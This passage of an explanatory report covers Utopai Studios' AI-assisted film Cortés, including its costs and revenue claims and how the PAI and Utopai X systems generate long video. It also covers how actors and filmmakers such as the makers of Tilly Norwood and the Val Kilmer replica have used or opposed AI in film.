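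The reduction from two films to one is harder to explain. As late as February 2026, Utopai Studios described two films of about 100 minutes each. K5's synopsis in April covered both stories, ending with the ruin of Tenochtitlan, so the makers may have compressed more than three hours of material into one film. Or they may have kept the second half for a sequel. The choice affects the budget, because a film that stopped at the ridge could leave out the siege. It also affects the distributors who bought *Cortés* in 2025 as a two-part epic by a first-time director. Neither Utopai nor K5 has said whether those distributors renegotiated.

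The role of live actors may have changed too. In November 2025, when the film had no cast, K5's catalogue labelled both parts "Animation". By July 2026, the Chinese outlet 封面新闻 was describing a hybrid in *25岁掌舵10亿美元估值AI影视独角兽 沈思琪* (2026), an article based partly on an interview with Shen. In this account, Banderas performs live and the filmmakers place his performance in digital settings built with PAI. That is more specific than anything in the company's own text on the film. If the 2025 label was accurate, casting Banderas turned an animated film into a partly live-action one, and probably a more expensive one.

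### What the film might cost

Shen told Forbes that a project like *Cortés* needs only 30 to 40 people, about ten of them in creative jobs and the rest in technical support. She would not give a budget. Forbes estimated that *Cortés* and *Space Nation* could each cost less than $10 million, and compared this with the $250 million or more behind a blockbuster such as *The Odyssey*. Two months later, 封面新闻 reported the crew size and the $10 million figure as fact, and added that the result would match effects that traditionally cost $250 million.

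The comparison with a blockbuster implies a saving of 96%. Waddington's version, with the same star and many of the same events, is a closer comparison. It was to cost $40 million, so a $10 million film would save 75%, before adjusting for inflation. Forbes also didn't say whether its estimate included a star's fee or a shoot in two countries. A crew of 40 sounds small for a production that has to light, dress and film Banderas as well as generate a city.

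### Revenue, investors and valuation

Sources differ on what the best-known figure for Utopai's income, $110 million, represents. According to a 2025 article that Utopai Studios reposted, the company had "already booked" roughly that much worldwide for *Cortés* and the series. Utopai's own summary of the article said the company had "generated" the money under its former name. Forbes wrote in May 2026 that the two titles "could fetch as much as" $110 million combined, and only if the producers delivered them.

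The second version cannot be right if Forbes's other figures are even roughly correct, because Cybever had earned less than a tenth of that sum in the 18 months before the rebrand. Forbes estimated revenue for all of 2025 at under $50 million. The first version could be true if "booked" meant signed contracts with most of the payment due on delivery, as is normal for pre-sales. But neither company has published the contracts or a list of buyers, so the $110 million is best read as a hope for what the titles will earn.

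Utopai also earns money by licensing PAI to other producers. In June, it reported $11 million in annual recurring revenue, according to TV Technology's *Utopai Studios Launches Pai 2.0, Cinematic Storytelling AI System*. That figure projects subscribers' current payments over a year, so it equals about $900,000 a month and assumes customers stay. Forbes wrote in May that the company "earned" the $11 million in PAI's first 60 days, which overstates what Utopai had received.

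The $1 billion valuation also comes from Forbes, which reported it in connection with Carmelo Anthony's investment. Neither side disclosed the amount he invested, but Forbes estimated it at around $5 million, which would buy 0.5% of the company at that valuation. An investor who buys so small a stake and also gets a production partnership has less reason to negotiate the price than one buying a fifth of the business. The valuation was at least 20 times the estimated revenue for 2025. Utopai's sponsored text in August called it the highest "independently reported" valuation for a studio of its kind. An independent outlet did report the figure, but that doesn't make it an independent appraisal.

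### The slate and the missing releases

Utopai Studios said in August that it had 25 original projects. By 22 November it listed 30, but only five were in production: *Cortés*, *Space Nation*, *Half Moon*, *The Most Serious Fart* and *Journey to the West*. Another four were proofs of concept, and 21 were in development, a stage that many film projects never leave. Some of the growth came from Asia, where the company had formed a joint venture, Utopai East, in November 2025 to develop Korean and Japanese stories. Utopai Studios said it absorbed the venture about ten months later.

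Forbes noted in May that Utopai had yet to release a full-length film or series. The November list showed no released title either, and its only dates were in 2027, so the company entered December 2026 without a released feature. *Half Moon* may be the first. 封面新闻 wrote in July that it would premiere at the Berlin film festival in February 2027, although filming began only in August and Utopai's list gave it no date. It is a small live-action drama about a girl and her aunt on a North Sea island, with AI used in selected shots, so it would be a poor test of whether the company can make an epic.

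## How Utopai's system makes long video

If *Cortés* runs for about 100 minutes, it will be hundreds of times longer than anything a current video model can generate in one go. Utopai divides the work between PAI, which reads the script, plans the shots and keeps track of the designs, and a video model called Utopai X, which generates the pictures. Utopai X is based on MiniMax H3, which the Shanghai company MiniMax released in the summer of 2026, and Utopai trained it further for film work, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *全球最大独立 AI 原生影视公司，要打造AI 版 Disney* (2026). Utopai has published little about how its model works, but MiniMax has described H3 in some detail, so H3 is the best available guide to how Utopai X generates pictures.

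### From noise to moving pictures

Fifteen seconds of widescreen video, at roughly 1,344 by 768 pixels and 24 frames a second, contains about 1.1 billion colour values. That is too much for a video model to work on directly, so a separate network, an autoencoder, is trained to compress video into a much smaller grid of numbers and rebuild the picture from it. According to MiniMax's technical description, H3's autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each and time by a factor of 4, and stores 24 numbers at each grid point, which reduces the 1.1 billion values to about 8.7 million. H3 then groups neighbouring grid points in fours, leaving about 91,000 patches, each covering 32 by 32 pixels over four frames.

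The model learns to make video by learning to clean it. Many recent models use a method called flow matching, as Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues found in *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation* (2025), a review of 32 papers. During training, the software mixes a compressed clip *x* with random noise *n*:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*n*

At *t* = 0 the clip is clean, and at *t* = 1 only noise remains. The model takes the mixture and must predict *n* − *x*, the direction from the clip to the noise. Going the opposite way leads back to the clip. Suppose one number in the clean clip is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4. At *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2. The correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, and stepping back gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the original number.

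To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise, with no original to recover. Its early predictions are rough, so it removes only a little noise at a time and predicts again after each step. Large shapes usually form before small details. The autoencoder then turns the cleaned-up grid into frames. H3 produces stereo sound in the same process.

A written prompt steers this procedure, which could otherwise produce any plausible video. H3 uses a language model to convert the prompt into numbers, which join the video patches in one long sequence. At each step, a mechanism called attention lets every patch use information from the words and from all the other patches. Reference images enter the same sequence, so a picture of a helmet can influence the patches where that helmet appears. Many models make each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference to follow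 the prompt more closely. MiniMax trained the released version of H3 to get this effect from a single prediction, which saves time.

H3 accepts up to nine reference images, three video clips and three sound clips, with a limit of 12 files in total. A user can also fix the first frame, the last frame or both. Another MiniMax system expands the user's request before it reaches the model. In the company's example of a ten-second scene with a starship captain, the expanded prompt describes two shots, the clothes, the light and the music, and places the cut at 4.5 seconds. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*, MiniMax kept this system and its high-resolution module out of the public release. Anyone who builds on the public files therefore has to prepare prompts another way, and PAI does this for its users.

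### Why long video is harder

The computation needed for attention grows quickly with a clip's length. If each of 91,000 patches can draw on every other, the model has to weigh about 8 billion pairs at each step. A clip twice as long has four times as many pairs. A 100-minute film is 400 times as long as a 15-second clip and would have 160,000 times as many, so nobody generates a feature in a single pass. MiniMax has trained H3 to skip many of the comparisons, which reduces the computation, but not enough to make a whole film feasible.

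In 2025 Elmoghany and colleagues found that the leading methods made 5 to 16 seconds of video. In longer videos, the characters' appearance and the layout of scenes began to drift, especially with several characters on screen. Some methods reached 150 seconds, but often by repeating nearly the same frames. Training data was part of the problem, because the open collections mostly held clips of a few seconds and rarely included information on the type of shot, the camera's movement or the characters' emotions.

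Researchers had tried several ways around the limit. Some systems first made still images, called keyframes, for the main moments of a story and then filled in the motion between them. This kept the story coherent but took longer. Others generated video in short chunks. MAGI-1, for example, made 24 frames at a time and used each chunk to guide the next. Working in chunks saves memory, but faults can appear at the joins, and mistakes build up because each new chunk is based on earlier output. If a scar moves from Cortés's left cheek to his right in one chunk, the next chunk may keep it there.

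By August 2026 the limit on a single clip had risen slightly. H3 made clips of 4 to 15 seconds, and Seedance 2.5, a rival from ByteDance, made 30-second clips, according to The Decoder. The bigger change was in what the models could do within a clip. H3 can generate several shots with cuts between them and accept any mix of text, pictures, video and sound as references.

Even so, 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), a hands-on comparison published the day after both models came out, found a trade-off between keeping a scene consistent and following shot instructions. One task called for an unbroken 15-second shot of a fox entering a museum at midnight and meeting a waking *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton. H3 kept the museum stable and made the scene look cinematic, but left out most of the shot instructions. Seedance carried out the camera moves but muddled the space. Both failed a task that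 required footage of a robot from several cameras. A few prompts cannot settle which model is better, but failing the multi-camera task matters for drama because directors often show the same action from several angles and expect the room to stay the same.

### The arithmetic of 400 segments

A 100-minute film consists of 400 segments of 15 seconds. If the lead character has a 99% chance of looking right in each segment, and faults are independent, the chance of looking right in all 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. If the chance per segment is 99.9%, the chance for the whole film is about 67%. With five characters in every segment, each with a 99.9% chance of looking right, the chance that all five look right throughout the film drops to about 14%.

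Reference images and stored designs make each segment more likely to come out right. They also stop faults from spreading. When every segment starts from the same approved picture of Cortés, a misplaced scar in segment 30 should not carry over to segment 31. This makes the assumption of independence more realistic than it would be if each segment copied the last. But a mistake in the approved picture will appear in every segment.

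Human review changes the result even more. Imagine a reviewer who notices 95% of the faulty segments, never rejects a good one, and has each rejected segment made again until a version passes:

| Chance that a newly generated segment is right | All 400 right, no review | All 400 right, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Practically zero | 11% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 67% | 98% |

If each segment has a 0.99 chance of being free of mistakes, the reviewer has to order only about four extra segments to raise the chance of a flawless film from 2% to 82%. At 0.90, the film needs more than 40 extra segments and probably still contains a mistake, so review works best on a system that is already fairly reliable. These probabilities are only examples, and real faults cluster in difficult scenes such as battles. Flawlessness is also a harsh standard, since ordinary films contain continuity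 errors that audiences forgive or never notice.

Retries are cheap at Utopai's list prices. Utopai X costs 93 credits a second, and 1,000 credits cost $15, so 100 minutes of video costs $8,370. Twenty attempts at every segment would cost about $167,000. Someone would still have to watch more than 33 hours of video and decide which attempts match.

### What PAI does with a script

Utopai Studios' *Why We Built PAI as Production Infrastructure* divides PAI into four components. One of them, the Narrative Analysis Engine, uses Utopai's own language model to read the screenplay, work out the characters and the look of the scenes, and draft storyboards, or drawings of the planned shots. From the early scenes of *Cortés*, it might list Marina, the coast where Cortés meets her, his helmet and his ships. Users can correct the list before they build on it.

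The Dynamic Planning Core turns the list into tasks and puts them in order. For example, PAI needs a design for Marina before it can generate a shot of her. Users see the results on what Utopai calls a canvas, a large visual workspace that holds the script's scenes, designs and clips.

The Persistent Memory Vault stores the designs and earlier decisions. A video model like H3 starts each clip from fresh noise and has no information about the previous one unless somebody supplies it, so PAI provides the same helmet design every time.

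The Adaptive Skills Framework then chooses a model for the task, from Utopai or another company, and writes the prompt. The choice of references to send with the prompt also matters. If Utopai X keeps H3's limit of nine images, a scene with five characters could not include a front and a side view of each, let alone the city behind them. Utopai Studios' *Production Assistive Intelligence*, the product page for PAI, calls choosing the references "smart reference routing".

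The rest of PAI is for the people who review the output, who can compare versions of a shot side by side, comment on them and approve them. PAI keeps a record of every generation. Finished clips go to a timeline for a rough cut, then to editing programs such as Premiere Pro and DaVinci Resolve. None of this guarantees consistency. Utopai tells users in its *Frequently asked questions* to check each result and says that a finished film "still depends on your creative judgment".

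The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote in *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026) that PAI's software agent would eventually learn each director's taste from past decisions and judge whether a shot fits the director's intention. Judging a shot is much harder than storing a director's choices, and the article gives no measurements of how well the agent does it.

### From one minute to "virtually limitless"

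Utopai used PAI on its own projects before opening it to the public on 5 March 2026. Shabanov (2026) reported in *Utopai Studios opens access to PAI long-form AI video model* that the launch version could make up to 16 shots and one minute of video. In a one-minute video with all 16 shots, each would last less than four seconds on average. Cuts that frequent are normal in an action scene, and they make the video easier to generate because the model does not have to sustain one continuous movement for a minute.

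Shabanov also reported that Utopai says PAI blocks protected characters and the likenesses of public figures, so the ordinary version should not generate Banderas. Utopai could presumably lift the block for a production that has an actor's permission, but its published description of the rule doesn't cover that case.

On 15 April the maximum video length rose to three minutes, which Utopai Studios (2026) called an industry first. The company said filmmakers were using PAI for previsualization, for shots that would normally be expensive, and for fixes such as changing an object or adjusting the light. PAI 2.0 followed in June, and Utopai planned to run the old version only until 2 July.

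PAI 2.0 added "2x2 keyframe generation" for each 15-second segment, according to TV Technology. This probably means a grid of four still images that set how the segment looks at four moments. Generating them together would help keep faces, costumes and lighting consistent, and a director could reject bad images before paying for any video. The method resembles the keyframe systems in the 2025 survey.

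Utopai also promised "virtually limitless extension". A system that works in segments can always add another, so Utopai can easily keep this promise in a literal sense, but that doesn't guarantee that much later segments will match the first.

Utopai advertises 4K video, but by November its price list included no video model above 1080p, which has about a quarter as many pixels. 4K was listed separately under "Upscale", a process that enlarges a finished clip and fills in plausible detail. Many films with heavy visual effects have been released in cinemas at about 2K, so this need not rule out a theatrical release. But invented detail in a crowd or a stone carving would be easier to see on a large screen.

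### The models and their training data

Utopai has changed how it describes PAI. In March, Utopai Studios' *Opening the Next Chapter of Cinematic Storytelling* called it "an AI model built for long-form video storytelling". After the three-minute version came out, the company wrote that PAI "was not designed to be another generation model" and presented it as infrastructure around such models. In the clearest descriptions, from autumn, PAI is the system and Utopai X is one of the models inside it.

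Utopai X cannot have been the model behind the spring versions, because MiniMax announced H3 on 31 July and released its files on 3 August, a month after PAI 1.0 was due to close. Utopai did not name the model that generated the video in its announcements for March, April and June. In its November price list, it offered "Standard" and "Pro" video models alongside Utopai X, but did not identify who made those two either.

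The origin of Utopai X is public. The ranking site Artificial Analysis labels it "based on MiniMax H3", which most Chinese coverage ignored, according to 钛媒体's *谁在捧杀Utopai X？*, a critical article from October. Utopai trained H3 further on data chosen for film work, including camera movement, light and how materials behave. It has not disclosed how much computing this took or what it cost, though 钛媒体 guessed at least $1 million. The work took less than two months if it began when H3's files became public.

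The Decoder reported that MiniMax's licence allows commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue. Forbes's estimate of Utopai's 2025 revenue is too imprecise to show whether the company is below that limit. Utopai may have a separate agreement with MiniMax, but its product page and FAQ mention neither an agreement nor a licence.

The training data is harder to trace. In April, Utopai said that it "does not train its models on copyrighted materials". Taken literally, this would exclude almost any modern film, including Utopai's own, so the company probably meant material that it had no permission to use. It also made the statement more than three months before H3 existed. MiniMax says it built H3's reference and editing tasks "entirely from real, natural data", but its launch post doesn't list the sources or their owners. Utopai can vouch for the examples it added,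 but not for the data H3 had already been trained on, unless MiniMax tells it what that data was.

Customers' work is another possible source of training data. Utopai's terms allow it to train models on what users upload and on what PAI generates for them, and the company advises users to read the terms before uploading confidential material. It offers large customers a private installation where they keep control of their data.

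Relying on H3 also limits Utopai's control over its own progress. 钛媒体 argued that MiniMax could release a better model and wipe out the advantage Utopai had paid for, and that the extra training might not transfer to a model with a different design. Utopai's reply, in effect, is that PAI can switch models and keep its plans, designs and records. That is a reasonable answer for the infrastructure, but the training invested in Utopai X could still be lost. Switching models halfway through a film could also change its look, even with the same references.

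### A battle scene, step by step

The makers of *Cortés* have not published their workflow in detail. 爱范儿 reported that for some swimming scenes, the crew of *Half Moon* first films the actors and real places, then uses AI to complete the surroundings. The *Cortés* team may work in the same order if it places live performances in digital settings. The following example applies that order to an imagined fight on a causeway out of Tenochtitlan.

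The director begins with previsualization. PAI breaks the scene into 12 shots and generates three rough, low-resolution versions of each, all five seconds long. At Utopai's list price this costs about $24. The director sees that the canoes arrive too early and that one camera position hides Cortés, and changes the plan before anyone builds a set.

Banderas then performs on a short piece of causeway on a stage, with a few stunt performers around him. The crew follows the chosen camera positions and lights him as if fires were burning across the water. This is close to ordinary filmmaking, and it has to be accurate. If the light on his face comes from the left and the burning city is on the right, the shot will look false however good the city is.

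The crew can add the lake, the city and the crowd in two ways. They can cut Banderas out of the footage and place him over a generated background, which leaves his recorded performance intact, or they can give the whole clip to the video model and describe the changes. Baptista reported for Reuters in July that H3 can edit existing footage and transfer movement from one video to another. Utopai Studios' *The orchestration engine for long-form storytelling* advertises similar video-to-video editing to brands.

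Giving the model the whole clip makes it easier to match shadows, smoke and splashes to the actor. But the model rebuilds every frame, including the face, and may slightly alter an expression. A careful production would compare the result with the original footage and restore the real face where they differ. Such changes could also matter under an actor's contract, since SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement requires consent for many digital changes to a performance.

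Revision comes last and probably takes the longest. If the director wants fewer canoes in shot 7, PAI generates the shot again from the same designs, and the team checks that the temple has not moved and that the soldiers still wear the same armour. Someone also has to check that the armour, boats and buildings suit 1520, because a reference image can repeat a historical mistake throughout the film. The approved shots then go to an editor, who may cut shot 7 if the scene works better without it.

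### What outside tests have measured

The best independent evidence is for Utopai X, not PAI as a whole. Artificial Analysis shows people two clips made from the same prompt, hides the models' names and asks which clip they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings. At the end of September, Utopai X ranked second for text-to-video with sound, behind Wan 3.0. It scored 1,150, against 1,146 for Seedance 2.5 and 1,136 for H3.

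Those gaps are small. On the usual Elo scale, a 14-point lead means that voters would prefer Utopai X to H3 about 52% of the time. They would prefer it to Seedance less than 51% of the time. In late October, Utopai X reached first place for turning images into video without sound, with 1,155 points and a margin of error of 19, according to 爱范儿's *前迪士尼 AI 高管出任 CPO，Utopai Studios 技术布局再提速* (2026), an article about Utopai appointing a former Disney AI executive as chief product officer. The result is relevant to PAI because PAI often starts from a reference picture. The ranking changes as new models and votes arrive.

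The results by category show more about what Utopai's training achieved. Utopai X came first in physics and in matching sound to picture, and second in camera control and in light and materials. 机器之心 reported that Utopai X beat H3 in seven of ten categories, with some of the largest gains in physics, sound and camera control. It apparently gained little or nothing in the other three. 虎嗅 had found H3 weak in camera control, so the extra training may have fixed a problem that matters to directors.

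No comparable outside test supports Utopai's claims about three-minute sequences, lasting memory and faster production. Voters at Artificial Analysis compare one short clip with another, so their votes don't measure whether a detail such as Cortés's helmet keeps its shape from the 12th shot of a film to the 300th.

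## Stars and filmmakers take sides, 2025 to 2026

Antonio Banderas is acting in *Cortés* and has no other publicly known involvement in the film. Other well-known people have given AI companies copies of their faces or voices, invested in them, or started their own. A lead actor may have little say over how a studio creates the city behind him, while an investor profits from the technology wherever customers use it.

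| Contribution | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| A performance | Banderas in *Cortés* |
| A replica of face or voice | Val Kilmer, through his estate; Michael Caine; Grimes |
| Money | Carmelo Anthony; Matthew McConaughey, who also uses a replica of his voice |
| Direction of a company | Ben Affleck; Darren Aronofsky; Natasha Lyonne |

Tilly Norwood, the character that caused the most anger, does not fit in the table, because no performer agreed to contribute anything to it.

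### Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, a former actor, runs the London company Particle6 and founded Xicoia, a studio for AI "talent", according to film.at's *KI-Figur Tilly Norwood erhält eigenen Film „Misaligned“* (2026). CBS News reported in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* that her team went through about 2,000 versions of the AI actor Tilly Norwood before presenting the character in 2025. Norwood, who looks like a young woman with long brown hair, had an Instagram account and a part in an online comedy sketch, but few people in Hollywood paid attention to either.

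That changed in September 2025, when van der Velden said at the Zurich film festival that talent agencies were interested in representing Norwood. An agency that signed Norwood would be putting it up for parts that the agency's human clients also wanted. Melissa Barrera suggested that actors leave any agency that did this, and Natasha Lyonne urged the guilds to boycott the agency. Emily Blunt called the idea "really, really scary" (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*).

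Van der Velden replied that Norwood was a creative work, not a replacement for a human being. She compared AI with animation, puppetry and computer graphics, which gave filmmakers new kinds of characters without ending acting. The comparison is fair up to a point, since people don't generally object that cartoon characters take actors' jobs. But cartoon characters usually have human voices, and their makers don't present them as rivals to living stars, whereas Norwood's promoters had talked of the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman.

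SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character generated by a program trained on professional performers' work without permission or pay. It also objected on artistic grounds that Norwood has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion", as quoted in The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film*. The union reminded producers that using a synthetic performer under a union contract requires notice and bargaining.

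The complaint about training is separate from the complaint about jobs. If Particle6 licensed every performance its software had learned from, the union could no longer call the training theft, but actors would still lose parts. Sean Astin, the union's president, has focused on training. He argues that AI characters are made from material their makers do not own, and that the people whose work is used must be credited and paid. His position does not rule out a synthetic performer whose makers have paid for their material. The union did not identify the performers whose work had gone into Norwood, which would have been difficult because companies that make video models rarely publish lists of their training data.

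In March 2026 Particle6 released a music video, *Take the Lead*, in which Norwood complains that critics overlook the human creativity behind it. On 6 July the company announced that it had begun developing *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama starring Norwood as an AI that develops human desires. The character has no body or childhood but can draw on everyone else's, so the plot is based on the union's complaint. Van der Velden called the film "funny, chaotic and self-aware" in ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026).

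The company also used the announcement to argue that AI films employ people. It plans to pair traditional directors, writers and editors with AI specialists, and says it has retrained dozens of film and television workers for the project. *Controversial AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) quotes van der Velden as saying that AI can support high-quality drama "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". If so, *Misaligned* will create work but save less money than enthusiasts for AI films expect. The union is defending acting jobs, which are not among the jobs she described.

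Richard Crouse, a Canadian film critic interviewed for the same report, hated the idea of giving a non-human a role that a human could have played. He also suspected a publicity stunt. *Misaligned* had no release date in July, and a company can say it is developing a film long before it has to show it can make one.

### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

Val Kilmer, the star of *The Doors* and *Batman Forever*, agreed to play Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, in *As Deep as the Grave*, a film about two real archaeologists working in the American Southwest in the 1920s. The brothers Coerte and John Voorhees cast him, but throat cancer kept him from filming his scenes, according to GeekTyrant's *AI-Generated Val Kilmer Takes Center Stage in New Clip*. He died of pneumonia in 2025, aged 65. In March 2026 the brothers' company, First Line Films, announced that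 it would create his performance with generative AI.

Kilmer's family supports the film. The brothers told ABC News that his estate approved the replica, received payment and supplied material for it (*AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film*, 2026). Coerte Voorhees, the director, has said that "this is what Val wanted". After a trailer shown in April drew criticism, Kilmer's daughter Mercedes went on television to defend the decision. She said her father had felt strongly that performers should establish a system of payment before lawmakers wrote the rules, and she called the film a historic precedent.

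Kilmer's own record gives this some support. A tracheostomy had damaged his voice, and in 2021 he worked with the company Sonantic on an AI version of it. But he was alive to judge the result, and restoring his voice was a more limited use of AI than generating a full performance. The family has not published any document in which he agreed to one. His children are probably the best witnesses to what he would have wanted, although the estate also has a financial interest in the answer.

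Filmmakers have finished a dead actor's part before. Brandon Lee died in an accident on the set of *The Crow* in 1993, and its director, Alex Proyas, took over *Cortés* from Paul Mignot in November 2026. The production of *The Crow* completed Lee's remaining scenes with a double and digital effects. Unlike Kilmer, who had filmed none of his role, Lee had already filmed most of his, so audiences were mainly watching his acting.

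On 2 December 2026 the Voorhees brothers presented a three-minute clip at a Reuters conference and then released it online. It shows an attack on the young Fintan during a dispute over a marriage. Coerte Voorhees compared the moment with the arrival of *Avatar* and *Star Wars*. The response was mixed, judging by the headline *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, and other viewers called the clip "soulless" (Outlaw, 2026).

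The harshest reply came in The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"*. John Voorhees had said that we keep losing people we love while their image stays with us. The A.V. Club answered that people already deal with this by grieving, and that the brothers were outsourcing that to AI. It also noted that the Kilmer in the clip is much younger than the man who died. An origin story may need a younger man, but a younger replica does more than fill in for the actor the brothers had cast.

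Crouse's objection, that the result isn't Kilmer's acting, is harder to meet because it applies even when the family authorises the use of his face. He calls the result "a mirage of Val Kilmer", made by a computer that has studied the old performances and can offer only a superficial guess at a new one. An actor makes choices that nobody could have predicted from earlier films, and no relative can make those choices for him.

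In December, Coerte Voorhees was still cutting the film down from a reported four and a half hours, so the size of Fintan's part may change. First Line Films expects to release the film in 2027.

### *Critterz*

Chad Nelson, a creative specialist at OpenAI, first made *Critterz*, an animated film about woodland creatures, as a short with DALL-E, the company's image generator. In September 2025 he announced a feature-length version with the London company Vertigo Films and the Los Angeles studio Native Foreign. Artists would draw sketches and feed them into GPT-5 and OpenAI's image models, and human actors would voice the characters, according to SpaceDaily's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025), a report by AFP.

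The producers planned to spend less than $30 million, finish in nine months and hold the premiere at Cannes in May 2026. According to AFP, a major animated feature usually costs $100 million to $200 million and takes three years. By that comparison, the plan would cut the budget by at least 70% and the schedule by 75%.

That comparison makes the project look more impressive than it should, because independent animators have always made films for less. *Flow*, the Latvian film that won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025, cost about €3.5 million and was made with free 3D software. *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an AI-animated feature from 2024, cost $405. *Critterz* costs so much more than either that most of its budget presumably goes to people, including writers who worked on *Paddington in Peru*. About 30 contributors will also share in any profits, which few studio animators do.

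Nelson said OpenAI could talk about its tools all day, but a finished film would be "a much better case study than me building a demo". The film's funding comes from Federation Studios, the Paris company that owns Vertigo, rather than from OpenAI.

By the spring of 2026, the sales and production company AGC Studios was taking *Critterz* to the Cannes film market, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is going Hollywood with ‘Critterz,’ and its Cannes-bound film used AI*. The producers had hoped for a festival premiere, which a place at the market does not include. The article gave no release date and still described the voice cast as "expected to be" human, which suggests that the actors had not yet recorded all their parts. The film would have been almost complete by then if the nine-month schedule had held.

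AFP did not list Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video generator, among the film's tools, so Sora's closure may not have affected the production. But nobody has explained what tool animates the generated images.

Stuart Ford, the head of AGC, presents AI as support for artists who remain in charge. *Critterz* fits this description better than the plans for *Misaligned* do, because actors still voice the characters and artists still draw. Animators may disagree, since they used to do the work between the sketch and the finished shot.

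### Voices for licence

Michael Caine retired from acting in 2023, at 90. Two years later he licensed his voice to ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech, and in June 2026 a replica of his voice narrated an audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey*. ElevenLabs timed the audiobook for the July release of Christopher Nolan's film of the poem. *Una IA clona la voz de Michael Caine para un audiolibro* (Vázquez, 2026) reported that Caine had given his consent.

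The recording lasts 13 hours, has 20 characters and AI-generated music and sound effects, and took six weeks to make, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета, which cited Variety. A professional narrator often needs two or three hours in the studio for each finished hour, so a person could have recorded the whole book in a week or two. ElevenLabs therefore benefited more from having a famous voice than from saving time. Caine, at 93, could lend his voice to a long book without spending those hours at a microphone. Whichever narrator would otherwise have had the job lost that work, and Crouse thought listeners were getting only "a sound-alike".

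Caine died at his London home on 1 December 2026 (AsiaOne, *Christopher Nolan, Hugh Jackman and others honour Oscar winner Michael Caine*, 2026). The terms of his licence are not public, so it is unclear whether ElevenLabs can make new recordings with the replica or who would have to approve them. But his wishes are much clearer than Kilmer's, because he agreed to the replica himself and lived to see its first long book.

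Matthew McConaughey is happy to have an AI replica of himself as long as he controls it. He has invested in ElevenLabs and uses its software to produce a Spanish audio version of his newsletter in his own voice. He has also registered trademarks on short recordings of himself, including his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright", to give his lawyers a way to act against unauthorised copies.

The musician Grimes gives permission far more freely. Through the program Elf.Tech, anyone may make songs with an AI version of her voice in return for half the royalties. She also has a cameo in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in American cinemas on 4 December 2026. Zack London, an AI artist known for the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin, directed the film. AI made every image in it, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*, and Grimes' cameo is also generated, according to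 mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026).

### Investors and founders

The basketball star Carmelo Anthony has a stake in Utopai, but that does not show what he thinks of any particular film. James Harden, another basketball star, worked with the company on an animated short inspired by his beard. Variety India published Utopai's account of both arrangements, which describes Anthony, but not Harden, as an investor. Neither man has an acting career to protect, so their support is weak evidence of how performers feel.

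Ben Affleck's involvement is more informative because he acts, writes and directs. He described the model built by InterPositive, the company he sold to Netflix in March 2026, as a way to deal with missing shots, replaced backgrounds and bad lighting. All three uses repair a film that people have already shot. In 2024 he said that films would be among the last things AI replaced, because it could imitate but not create. The model fits that view, though he also had a large financial interest in persuading Hollywood that such tools were harmless.

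Trey Parker and Matt Stone, the creators of *South Park*, had started earlier. Their effects company Deep Voodoo, founded in 2020, made Billy Joel look decades younger in a 2024 music video for one of his songs.

Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, set up the company Primordial Soup and began a partnership with Google DeepMind in 2025. Its first short film, *Ancestra*, directed by Eliza McNitt, combined filmed actors with AI-generated images, including images of a newborn baby. The company's series about the American Revolution, *On This Day… 1776*, began in January 2026 and drew a lot of mockery. It used human actors only for the voices and AI to generate the characters' faces and bodies.

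Natasha Lyonne is the clearest example of someone who accepts one use of AI and rejects another. She co-founded the AI studio Asteria, which announced in April 2025 that she would direct *Uncanny Valley*, a feature combining live action with AI. Five months later she called for a boycott of any agency that dealt with Norwood. The two positions are compatible, though some critics saw hypocrisy. Asteria's partner Moonvalley says it trained its video model only on licensed footage, and *Uncanny Valley* is meant to have human actors, so Lyonne can object to Norwood over both training and jobs without objecting to her own film. This defence depends on Moonvalley having described its data accurately.

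Less famous filmmakers hold similar views. Jeff Most, a producer of *The Crow*, told Pierrepont that AI had potential for visual effects and reducing costs, but that a digital actor could not do what a human actor does. "Screen acting lives in the eyes," he said. Matthew Nevin, an independent producer and director, also accepts AI as a production tool but not as a substitute for performers.

### Paul Schrader's film without actors

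Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver* and directed *First Reformed*, has gone the furthest of the established directors in embracing AI. In 2025 he asked ChatGPT for ideas for Paul Schrader films and said he was stunned by how original they were. In September 2026 he said he would make *Three Guns at Dawn* entirely with AI-generated characters instead of well-known actors. His answer to people worried about employment was "Those jobs are gone, babe," according to the headline of The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely* (2026).

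Utopai and Ex Machina are using AI in *Cortés* to build the world around a famous actor, while Schrader wants to use it to make films without famous actors. The makers of *Cortés* still think a star is worth having, since a month after Schrader's remark they were publicising Banderas as the human centre of their film.

### Refusal, consent and wide use

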